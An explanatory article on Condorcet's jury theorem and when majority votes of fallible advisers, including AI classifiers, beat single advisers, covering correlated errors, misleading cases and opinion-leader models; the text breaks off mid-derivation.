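# The Condorcet jury theorem and when pooling fallible advisers improves accuracy

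## What the theorem says and why it holds

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory that gives conditions under which someone who gets yes/no advice from several fallible advisers is more likely to be right by following the majority than by following any one adviser. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. Political theorists now use it to argue that democracies can make good decisions. Economists and legal scholars apply it to committees and juries, and computer scientists use it to explain why several imperfect classifiers can be more accurate together than alone.

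A patient with an ambiguous medical scan, for example, might ask three doctors whether it shows cancer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes the same situation with machines, where someone submits one scan to several diagnostic systems, and one reports nothing concerning while another reports possible cancer. The patient cannot check the answers but still has to act. The theorem gives how much such a patient gains, under idealized conditions, by asking three advisers and following the majority.

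### The setting and the formula

The vocabulary comes from juries and elections, but it fits any source of yes/no judgments. Each source is called a voter, whether it is a juror, a doctor, a reviewer or an AI model. A panel is a group of voters whose judgments are combined. The voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The state is the fact that determines which one is correct, such as whether the defendant is guilty or whether a tumor is present.

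The correct answer must not depend on the vote. If a club votes on where to hold its dinner, and the right place is whichever place wins, then no voter can be mistaken and there is no accuracy to measure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann require that what is correct not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. Questions of logic and observable fact easily meet this requirement. Moral and political questions are harder, because some critics deny that they have correct answers. In elections, the question itself is often ambiguous. People choosing a president may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and these questions can have different correct answers.

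In its modern form, the theorem assumes an odd number *n* of voters, so that ties cannot occur. All voters have the same competence *p*, the probability of being right, averaged over all cases of the kind in question. Their errors are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right. Each votes for the option they judge correct, and the panel adopts the option that more than half choose. Majority accuracy is the probability that this option is correct. If *p* is greater than one half, majority accuracy rises as *n* grows and approaches 1.

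Under these assumptions the number of correct votes behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability *p*. To find majority accuracy, one takes every number of correct votes *k* that amounts to a majority, works out its probability, and adds up the results:

$$P_{\text{maj}}(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The symbol in large parentheses is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters are right. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one in error. The sum is 0.648, against 0.6 for a single voter. The same calculation for other panels gives these values of majority accuracy:

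| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.988 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 | below 0.001 |

A majority's accuracy depends heavily on the competence of its voters. One voter with competence 0.8 is more likely to be right than the majority of a panel of eleven with competence 0.6, and a majority of voters who are barely better than a coin toss is reliable only when the group is very large. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet himself repeatedly wrote that the enlightenment of the decision makers matters more than any structural feature of the vote.

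In each column, the entry in the bottom row and the entry in the row for 0.6 add up to 1. Voters who are right with probability 0.4 are wrong with probability 0.6, so the theorem applies to their errors, and the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*, a 2009 article, calls this the "dark side" of the theorem. If each voter is right with probability exactly one half, the majority of a panel of any odd size is also right with probability one half. A person who does not know whether the advisers are right more or less than half the time therefore does not know whether asking more of them will help or hurt.

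### Why larger panels do better

The limit follows from the law of large numbers, the principle that the share of heads in a long run of tosses settles near the coin's true probability of heads. Likewise, the share of correct votes in a large panel settles near *p*. If *p* is above one half, a share close enough to *p* is too, so the majority is right.

The panel size needed for a given accuracy depends on how far *p* is from one half. The share of correct votes has a standard deviation of the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 101 voters of competence 0.6 that is about 0.05, so the correct side loses only if the share falls about two standard deviations below 0.6, which happens about one time in fifty. At competence 0.51, the margin above one half is a tenth as large. Because the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of *n*, matching that accuracy takes roughly a hundred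 times as many voters, about 10,500.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, turn this reasoning into a short proof. They use Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a random quantity lands far from its average, to show that the probability of a wrong majority is at most

$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

For *p* = 0.6, the bound is 24/*n*. It is crude, since for 101 voters it allows an error rate of 24 percent when the true figure is about 2 percent. But it shrinks to zero as *n* grows, which is enough for the proof.

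Each addition of two voters also makes the panel more accurate, which the law of large numbers alone doesn't show. Suppose a panel starts with one voter of competence 0.6 and adds two more with the same competence. The new voters change the decision only when both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong decision with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the rise in accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648.

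The argument works for an odd panel of any size. Two extra votes cannot overturn a lead of three or more, so they matter only when the existing votes stood one apart. In such a close vote all the ballots but one cancel out, and the panel is in the position of the single voter in the example. Rescues then outnumber spoiled decisions in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, or three to two at competence 0.6. Shteingart and colleagues give the exact gain from adding two voters to a panel of *n* = 2*m* + 1:

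$$\binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when *p* is below it, so below one half every added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate. Above one half, each added pair helps less than the one before, because close votes become rarer as the panel grows. At competence 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 4.8 percentage points, from three to five adds 3.5, and from five to seven adds 2.8.

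Shteingart and colleagues prove that no other way of using the same votes is more accurate than majority rule, provided that the voters are equally competent and independent and that the two options were equally likely to be correct before anyone voted. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides the odds by the same number, so the option with more votes always has the better odds.

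### Two separate conclusions

The theorem contains two claims, and one can hold without the other. The first, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call increasing reliability, is that larger panels are right more often than smaller panels or single voters. The second, which they call infallibility, is that the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the panel grows without limit. Someone choosing between one adviser and five needs only the first claim. Infallibility, which is much harder to believe, concerns electorates of millions.

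The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats infallibility as evidence against any set of assumptions that implies it, because large electorates do make mistakes. Such assumptions usually fail because voters share a cause of error. If every voter has read the same misleading report, adding more voters who have read it may improve majority accuracy up to some ceiling but will not bring it to 1. Increasing reliability can therefore hold where infallibility fails. The reverse can happen when voters differ in skill, because adding a few weak voters may lower a good panel's accuracy even if a vast panel would still get the answer right.

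### More than two options

Many decisions involve more than two options, and a voter choosing among five may well be right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, showed that the theorem extends to such cases under plurality rule, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Voters must still be independent and alike, but each only needs to be more likely to choose the correct option than to choose any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and the probability that it wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, voters meet this condition whenever their probability of being right exceeds 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options.

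This again follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. In a large electorate, the vote shares settle near 40, 35 and 25 percent, so the correct option wins even though most people voted for another option. List and Goodin calculate that it wins with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001.

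Small panels gain much less from this extension than electorates do. If each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.34 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.33, the correct option wins outright among eleven voters with probability 0.268, which is worse than one voter alone. This is partly because List and Goodin count a tie for first place as a failure, and ties are common in small groups with several options. They proved that the correct option is the most likely winner and that its chance of winning approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann only conjecture that accuracy improves steadily with size, and the result for eleven voters shows that this improvement depends on how the panel treats ties.

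Panels can also ask voters to rank all the options. List and Goodin simulated several rules that use full rankings, including the Borda count, which awards each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. They concluded that for reasonably large electorates all the standard rules select the correct option about equally well. That holds in most of their scenarios, but in one with 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality rule succeeded with probability 0.666 and the Borda count with probability 0.760. A panel of moderate size facing a hard question may therefore gain something by asking for rankings. These figures depend on a simple assumption about how voters rank the options they do not put first.

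### Condorcet's book and the conditions

Condorcet presented the theorem in a nearly 500-page essay on applying probability to majority decisions, which scholars cite far more often than they read. He wrote that almost all of its results agree with "that which the simplest reason would have dictated" (Urken's translation), and he counted himself lucky to support even one useful truth with a mathematical demonstration. He knew that his assumptions were simplifications, and in the fourth part of the essay he considers voters who differ in their chances of being right, assembly members who influence one another's votes, and the effect of bad faith.

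The theorem fell into obscurity after Condorcet's death. Duncan Black, a pioneer of the mathematical study of voting, revived interest in it in 1958, though he rejected the idea that an election has an independently correct result. The political scientist Bernard Grofman seems to have given the theorem its present name in 1975. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that voters could be independent enough for it to apply, and political theorists still disagree about how much it proves.

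Modern authors divide up the theorem's assumptions differently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists equal competence, reliability, independence, a choice between two options, and a vote by every voter for exactly one of them. The ballot's designer can ensure the last two. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Guillermo Owen adds an assumption that Condorcet left implicit, that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent defendant as to free a guilty one. This assumption is easy to overlook, and the theorem can fail when it is false. Suppose every juror votes correctly in 90 percent of cases with a guilty defendant but in only 40 percent of cases with an innocent one. If half the defendants are guilty, competence averages 65 percent, yet a very large jury would convict nearly everyone and be right only about half the time.

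That leaves four conditions on the voters themselves:

1. Competence. Voters are right more often than wrong on the kind of question at hand. If they are wrong more often than right, every enlargement of the panel makes its decisions worse.
2. Independence. One voter's error does not make another's more likely. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports on three AI classifiers that identified members of the public among speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent. Had their errors been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, one point better than the best classifier alone, and all three ran on the same underlying model.
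3. Equal skill. All voters have the same competence, so that it makes no difference who joins the panel, and each vote deserves the same weight.
4. Sincere voting. Each voter chooses the option that looks better on his or her own private evidence, which theorists call the voter's signal. Voters who all want the right decision may still have reason to do otherwise, once they consider when a single vote changes the result.

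## Why independence and competence are hard to secure together

Preventing advisers from talking to each other does not make their errors independent. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007, as the US housing market starts to fall, whether a recession is coming. The government makes sure that the economists cannot communicate, but they may still all be wrong. They read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will predict growth. They may also interpret the figures with the same mistaken theory. Even bad weather could make their errors coincide by giving them all headaches.

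A common cause influences two or more of the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language, concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. For AI advisers, Sasahara and colleagues mention shared training data and lineage. A private cause, such as a bad night's sleep or a clue that a single juror noticed, influences only one vote. Some users ask one model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Everything the model learned in training is then common to all the votes, and only the randomness in generating each answer is private.

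Common causes usually make voters err together. If economists rely on the same published figures and one of them is wrong, that is some evidence that the figures are misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

### Three meanings of independence

Whether one voter's error makes another's more likely depends on what one already knows about the case.

The original theorem assumes unconditional independence, which means independence across all cases of a given kind taken together. This can fail even without shared evidence if one state is easier to recognize than the other. The jurors in the earlier example judge 90 percent of guilty defendants correctly but only 40 percent of innocent ones, and each is right 65 percent of the time overall. But if one juror was right, the defendant was probably guilty, so the probability that a second juror was right rises to about 75 percent.

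Independence given the state avoids this problem. It requires that, among guilty defendants alone or innocent defendants alone, one juror's being right does not change the chance that another is right. Many modern versions of the theorem assume this. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) gives an example in which the assumption clearly fails. Suppose we know which option is correct, and we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters chose the other one. Something about the case must be misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too.

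Independence given all common causes goes further by holding fixed the state and everything else that influences more than one vote, such as the testimony, the jury's discussion and the temperature of the room. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle supports this version. According to the principle, events that do not influence each other become independent once one holds their common causes fixed. For example, a sore throat and a fever tend to occur together because flu causes both. Among people who have flu, a sore throat makes a fever no more likely if flu is the only cause they share.

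A voter's specific competence is the probability that the voter is right given all these facts about a case. The case is misleading if this probability is below one half and neutral if it is exactly one half. Competence in the ordinary sense is the average of specific competence over all cases, weighted by how often each case occurs.

### Dietrich's argument

Dietrich begins with a defense of the original theorem that sounds convincing. In this defense, judges only occasionally face misleading evidence, so each judge is right more often than wrong. If we hold fixed the evidence and discussion in a given case, nothing else could link the judges' errors, since they do not look at each other's ballots. Competence and independence therefore both seem to hold.

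The mistake is that the defense uses two different probabilities. The claim about competence concerns a case drawn at random from all court cases. The claim about independence concerns one particular case, with its evidence fixed. Dietrich's own argument has three premises:

1. One can expect errors to be independent only given all the common causes of the votes.
2. Given all the common causes, some cases are misleading, so specific competence does not always exceed one half.
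3. One can expect voters to be right more often than wrong only over a broad class of cases, in which the common causes vary.

It follows that whichever probability one uses, at least one of the theorem's two main conditions lacks support. Dietrich and Spiekermann set out the resulting dilemma in a handbook chapter, roughly as follows:

| What one holds fixed | Is independence plausible? | Is competence above one half plausible? |
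|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The state | No | Yes |
| The state and all common causes | Yes | No |

Voters could satisfy both independence and competence in a class of cases that contained no misleading ones. Dietrich claims that real decisions rarely come from such a class, or at least that nobody can tell when they do.

The premise about independence rests on Reichenbach's principle, which applies only if the votes do not influence each other. Even then there are exceptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe an intelligence agency that knows two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches the first suspect and another watches the second. Suppose the first agent predicts a meeting, but none takes place. The first suspect must have left home, so the second stayed in, and the second agent will probably predict no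 meeting. Given the state, one agent's error makes the other more likely to be right, although their predictions have no common cause. This can happen only when the state depends on things that different voters observe separately. It is less of a concern for a jury, where the crime took place before anyone looked at the evidence.

Holding many facts fixed also has a drawback. If all the relevant evidence is shared, only private distractions such as hunger or inattention can make voters differ. Dietrich points out that a perfectly rational voter would ignore these, so the evidence would determine the vote, and specific competence would be either 1 or 0. A panel of such voters would satisfy independence trivially, and its majority would be exactly as accurate as any one member.

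Examples of misleading evidence are easy to find. An innocent defendant may confess to protect the real murderer, or may look exactly like the person in security footage. A team of doctors may rely on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. In such cases, a voter is likely to be right only if they miss or misread the evidence.

It is hard to tell whether specific competence holds in a particular case. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests guilt and predict that nearly everyone will vote to convict. Specific competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent. To find out which, the observer would have to know the answer that the jury is supposed to supply. So competence may well hold in a single case, but nobody can rely on it. Over a whole class of cases, the problem is instead that independence is known to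 fail.

Dietrich supports the claim that voters are competent over a broad class of cases by arguing that systematic incompetence is unstable, since people who notice that they are wrong more often than right can start voting the opposite way. This argument is stronger for panels whose members learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while a juror may never learn whether the defendant was guilty. Competence also depends on which cases the panel gets. The same voters can be competent over all criminal trials and incompetent over a set of trials selected for their deceptive evidence.

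### When every voter gathers fresh evidence

Both conditions might hold for a panel whose members each vote on separate evidence. Suppose several doctors each test the same patient for a virus, and each votes only on their own result. An extra doctor brings new evidence, whereas an extra juror only brings another reading of the same evidence. Condorcet's conclusions hold if every test is more likely than not to give the right result, whether or not the virus is present, and if the tests err independently.

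Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, distinguish two kinds of private evidence. A generated signal is like a noisy measurement of the state. An interpreted signal is a prediction that someone makes by viewing the world through their own categories. Hong and Page find that independence given the state is a reasonable starting assumption for generated signals, but requires a special and unlikely structure for interpreted ones. Most expert advice is closer to interpretation than to measurement.

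Even laboratory tests may share a cause of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that something in the patient's physiology could make every virus test unreliable, just as a liquid's acidity could spoil every chemical test for a certain molecule. Repeating the test a hundred times would not help such a patient. The exception therefore holds only to the extent that the tests fail for different reasons, and it does not cover questions on which no new evidence can be produced.

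### A theorem that allows for misleading cases

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by keeping independence and weakening the condition on competence. Their result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, has two assumptions. First, the voters' errors are independent given the state and all common causes. Second, all voters have the same specific competence in any given case, and across cases it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a specific competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, and one of 0.9 at least as common as one of 0.1.

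Under these assumptions majority accuracy never falls as the panel grows, and outside a few degenerate cases it rises. Its limit is usually below 1. If *q* is the specific competence in a randomly drawn case, the limit is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_{\text{maj}}(n) = \Pr\left(q > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(q = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The formula comes from applying the law of large numbers to each case separately. A very large panel is almost always right if *q* is above one half, almost always wrong if it is below, and right half the time in a neutral case.

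Suppose specific competence is 0.8 in 80 percent of cases and 0.2 in the other 20 percent. A single voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table gives majority accuracy for larger panels. Its last column shows what accuracy would be if equally competent voters made unconditionally independent errors.

| Voters | Cases with specific competence 0.8 | Misleading cases | All cases | With independent errors |
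|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.800 | above 0.999 |

This panel can't exceed 80 percent accuracy however many voters it has, and with nine it already reaches about 79. Adding voters makes the panel less accurate in the misleading cases, where a single voter is right one time in five and a majority of nine only one time in fifty. After the first few voters, the panel can improve noticeably only if fewer cases are misleading, which might mean finding better evidence or training the voters to recognize when evidence is misleading.

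Accuracy rises in this example because the helpful cases outnumber the misleading ones. Each misleading case can be paired with a case in which specific competence is 0.8. The majority accuracies in the two cases always add up to 1, so a panel of any size is right half the time across these pairs, which make up 40 percent of all cases. In the other 60 percent, specific competence is always 0.8 and Condorcet's original reasoning applies. The same pairing works for any distribution that meets the theorem's condition, which is why the condition compares equal distances above and below one half.

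Without that condition, a larger panel can be less accurate even though its members are competent on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of voters who each have a 99 percent chance of being right in half of all cases and a 49 percent chance in the other half, for an average of 74 percent. A very large panel gets all the easy cases right and all the others wrong, so it is right only 50 percent of the time. But the decline is slow. Three voters do slightly better than one, a panel of 101 is right about 71 percent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 63 percent.

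Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this example as artificial, since specific competence takes only two values, which are not equally far from one half. But a panel could plausibly find most questions very easy and a minority slightly misleading. If specific competence were 0.95 in 60 percent of cases and 0.45 in the rest, one voter would be right 75 percent of the time and a vast panel only 60 percent. The theorem's condition is weaker than Condorcet's but still a substantial assumption about how difficulty varies from case to case. Cases where specific competence is just below one half matter little for a panel of three or five, but they could matter a great deal for an electorate.

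*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for voters who are independent and equally competent given their shared causes, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that those causes push accuracy below one half. The proof excludes cases where accuracy is exactly one half. If shared causes make some cases harder than others but always leave accuracy above one half, the probability of a correct majority still approaches one as the group grows, only more slowly. Two panels whose members err together equally often may therefore differ greatly in how accurate their majorities can become, depending on whether shared causes ever push members' accuracy below one half.

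### When all voters read the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study the most familiar common cause, shared evidence, separately. In their model, the state influences the votes only through the evidence. This fits a courtroom well, since the law generally requires jurors to ignore anything they learned elsewhere.

The model assumes that every body of evidence has a best reading, the verdict that an ideal observer would reach from that evidence without knowing the truth. It also assumes that each juror reaches the best reading with a probability above one half, and that jurors are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the best reading approaches one, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the best reading is right.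 Adding jurors removes mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but not mistakes that even an ideal observer would make because the evidence is misleading.

If the best reading of the evidence is right in 90 percent of cases and each juror finds it with probability 0.6, a single juror is right 58 percent of the time. A majority of 101 jurors finds the best reading with probability 0.979 and is right about 88 percent of the time. No jury, however large, is right more than 90 percent of the time. In most earlier models where jurors follow an opinion leader, the majority's accuracy still approached certainty as the jury grew, as long as the jurors did not follow the leader too closely.

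A jury can be no more accurate than the best reading of the evidence allows, and it may be much less accurate. Dietrich and List assume that jurors are better than chance at interpreting every possible body of evidence, but the economists of 2007 might not have been. If they all used the same faulty theory, they could have misread figures that an ideal observer would have understood, and adding more economists of the same school would have made the group more likely to misread them.

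The model also limits how much confidence a unanimous verdict can justify. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that the best reading of the evidence is right in 90 percent of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Twelve jurors, each with a 0.6 chance of finding the best reading, all vote to convict. If each juror instead had a 0.6 chance of being right about the defendant, and their errors were independent given the state, the probability of guilt would be about 99 percent. In Dietrich and List's model it is about 89 percent, and it never rises above 90 percent however many jurors agree, so a court that required 95 percent could not convict on this evidence.

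### Very specific claims

Competence can also fail because of how a question is worded. Suppose a panel of climate scientists has to say whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even excellent scientists will usually have evidence that fits 2.2 or 2.4 about as well, so most of them will reject the claim when it is true. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann compare this to the claim that someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast, which is hard to believe even if it is true.

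The problem doesn't show in the voters' average accuracy. If such a claim is true in 2 percent of cases, and voters accept 30 percent of the true ones and reject 99 percent of the false ones, each voter is right almost 98 percent of the time. But a single voter recognizes three true claims in ten, a majority of nine recognizes only one in ten, and the majority of a very large panel recognizes practically none. Someone who needs to know when a rare and precise claim is true would do better to ask one of these voters than to take a majority vote of a hundred.

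The philosopher David Estlund raised a version of this problem as an objection to jury theorems. He pointed out that almost any option is a bundle of more specific ones. A choice between a road bridge and a footbridge could also be described as a choice between one exact road bridge design and every other possible bridge, and voters' competence may change with the description. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the objection applies only when one option is far more specific than the other, and only to versions of the theorem that require competence in each state separately. Even so, anyone who writes questions for a panel has to take care that the two answers are comparably specific.

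When the question is about a quantity, the panel can give estimates instead of yes/no votes. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall that the statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English fair and reported the result in 1907. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Yet very few people in such a crowd would have said yes if asked whether the ox weighed exactly 1,198 pounds. Estimates can still share a cause of error. If all the climate scientists rely on a model that predicts too much warming, their median estimate will be too high.

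## How correlated errors limit what a majority can gain

Voters who share evidence, theories or training tend to be wrong about the same cases. The effect on the majority's accuracy depends on exactly how their errors overlap. If three voters are each right two times in three and err independently, their majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 74 percent. Without independence, the majority's accuracy could be anything from one half to 1.

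If three voters are each wrong one time in three, the majority is always right when exactly one voter is wrong in every case, because the other two outvote that one. The majority is right only half the time when all three voters are right in half of the cases and exactly two are wrong in the other half, with every pair equally likely. Each voter is still wrong one time in three. The majority can't do worse, because the three voters make one error per case on average and a wrong majority takes at least two, so it can occur in at most half of the cases. Mixing the two arrangements gives every accuracy in between.

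The same counting argument applies to any panel. A majority of *n* voters with competence *p* is wrong with probability at most 2*n*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is less than twice the error rate of a single voter. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is therefore right at least 60 percent of the time, no matter how the errors overlap.

Errors do the most damage when they come in bare majorities, because the remaining voter's correct answer is then wasted. The majority is then right less often than three perfect copies, which would be right two times in three. Someone who knew that a panel's errors always came in bare majorities could follow the panel when it was unanimous, side with the lone dissenter when it split, and never be wrong. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman with showing in 1984 that, for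 some patterns of correlation, a rule under which extra votes can count against an option is more reliable than majority rule. Using such a rule requires knowing the pattern in advance.

### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, written *r*, is the ordinary correlation between two voters' records of right and wrong answers. It is 1 if they are always right and wrong together and 0 if their errors are independent. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and any two scores have covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The total score of *n* voters has a variance made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

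$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share correct}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

With independent voters this shrinks to zero as the panel grows, which is why Condorcet's majority approaches certainty. With a fixed positive correlation it shrinks only to *rp*(1 − *p*). A panel of *m* independent voters would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, and setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes:

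$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At an error correlation of 0.25, nine voters count as three independent ones, and a hundred count as 3.9. For any positive correlation *r*, the effective number of voters stays below 1/*r*, so no panel with a correlation of 0.25 can count as more than four. If some pairs are more correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs.

Negative correlation makes the effective number larger than *n*, but the correlation can be only slightly negative in a large group. Variance can't be negative, so *r* can't be lower than −1/(*n* − 1). Three voters reach their limit of −0.5 when exactly one of them is wrong on each question. For 101 voters the limit is −0.01. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the simplest form of the reason, which is that if two jurors always disagree on a yes/no question, a third has to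 agree with one of them.

The effective number of votes describes how widely the share of correct votes varies around *p*. A majority fails only when that share drops below one half, and two panels with the same average and spread can differ greatly in how often this happens. A panel with an effective number of four therefore may not have the same accuracy as four independent voters. Two models of dependence show how large the difference can be.

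### Voters who copy a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied a panel influenced by an opinion leader. In the usual version, the leader has no vote but forms a judgment with competence *p*. Each voter copies the leader with probability *c*, and otherwise votes on an independent judgment that also has competence *p*. The leader might be a pundit, a senior colleague, or an outside condition that sways everyone the same way. Two voters' errors match perfectly if both copy, which happens with probability *c*², and are independent otherwise. The error correlation is therefore *c*².

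Suppose the panel is very large. When the leader is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who did not copy, and their share settles near (1 − *c*)*p*. The majority survives the leader's mistake if this share is above one half, which requires

$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For *p* = 0.7, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.286. Below it, the majority in a very large group is almost always right. Above it, the majority is right only when the leader is, so its accuracy is 70 percent, the same as a single voter's.

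| Copying probability | Error correlation | 1 voter | 9 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, accuracy rises as the panel grows to nine voters, then falls. In a small panel, the voters who think for themselves sometimes happen to be numerous enough to outvote those who copied a mistaken leader. This hardly ever happens in a large panel.

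Near the threshold, the effective number of votes is almost useless for predicting the majority's accuracy. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 12.8 if *c* is 0.28 and 11.1 if *c* is 0.30. Yet the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent when *c* is 0.28 and falls back to the leader's 70 percent when *c* is 0.30, even though eleven independent voters of the same competence would be right 92 percent of the time.

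*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to voters of unequal competence who may approve any number of several options. Let Δ be the margin by which the average voter's private judgment is more likely to favor the correct option than any given wrong one. If *c* is below Δ/(1 + Δ), the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. With two options and *p* = 0.7, Δ is 0.4 and the threshold is again 2/7. The condition does not depend on the leader's competence, so below the threshold a large enough panel is almost always right even if the leader is always wrong.

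With a margin of 0.4 and two options, their bound requires 89 voters to guarantee 95 percent accuracy if *c* is 0.1 and 417 if *c* is 0.2. These figures are conservative because the bound covers even the worst possible leader. If the leader is right 70 percent of the time, the table shows that 101 voters already exceed 95 percent accuracy at *c* = 0.2.

In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) used the same bound to compare the benefits of reducing copying and raising competence. For a panel with a margin of 0.5 and a copying probability of 0.2, lowering the copying probability by about 0.05 protects against a mistaken leader as much as widening the margin by 0.1. With two options, widening the margin by that amount requires raising competence from 0.75 to 0.80. So reducing copying by one percentage point protects the panel from a mistaken leader roughly as much as raising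 competence by one percentage point.

*Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) showed that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions. In the original model the leader is no better than the voters. Suppose instead that the leader is right 90 percent of the time and each voter only 55 percent. A majority of three independent voters is right 57 percent of the time, but this rises to 80 percent if each voter copies the leader half the time. A very large panel that copies this much is right only as often as the leader, 90 percent of the time. Independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time do better than that once there are more than about 160 of them.

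### A shared factor behind every vote

The other model lets a shared cause vary by degrees. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, and Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply it to panels of AI models. An unobserved score determines whether voter *i* is right:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

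*W* is the shared factor, which one can think of as how easy the case is for everybody, and *ε* is the voter's private luck. All these variables are independent and standard normal, meaning that they follow the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the scores standard normal and make *ρ* the correlation between any two scores, called the latent correlation. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A voter is wrong when the score falls below −Φ⁻¹(*p*), which happens with probability 1 − *p*.

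A very large panel is wrong almost exactly in the misleading cases. Private luck is as likely to be good as bad, so a case is misleading when √*ρ* *W* is below the cutoff by itself. The error that remains however many voters join is therefore the probability that *W* is below −Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*:

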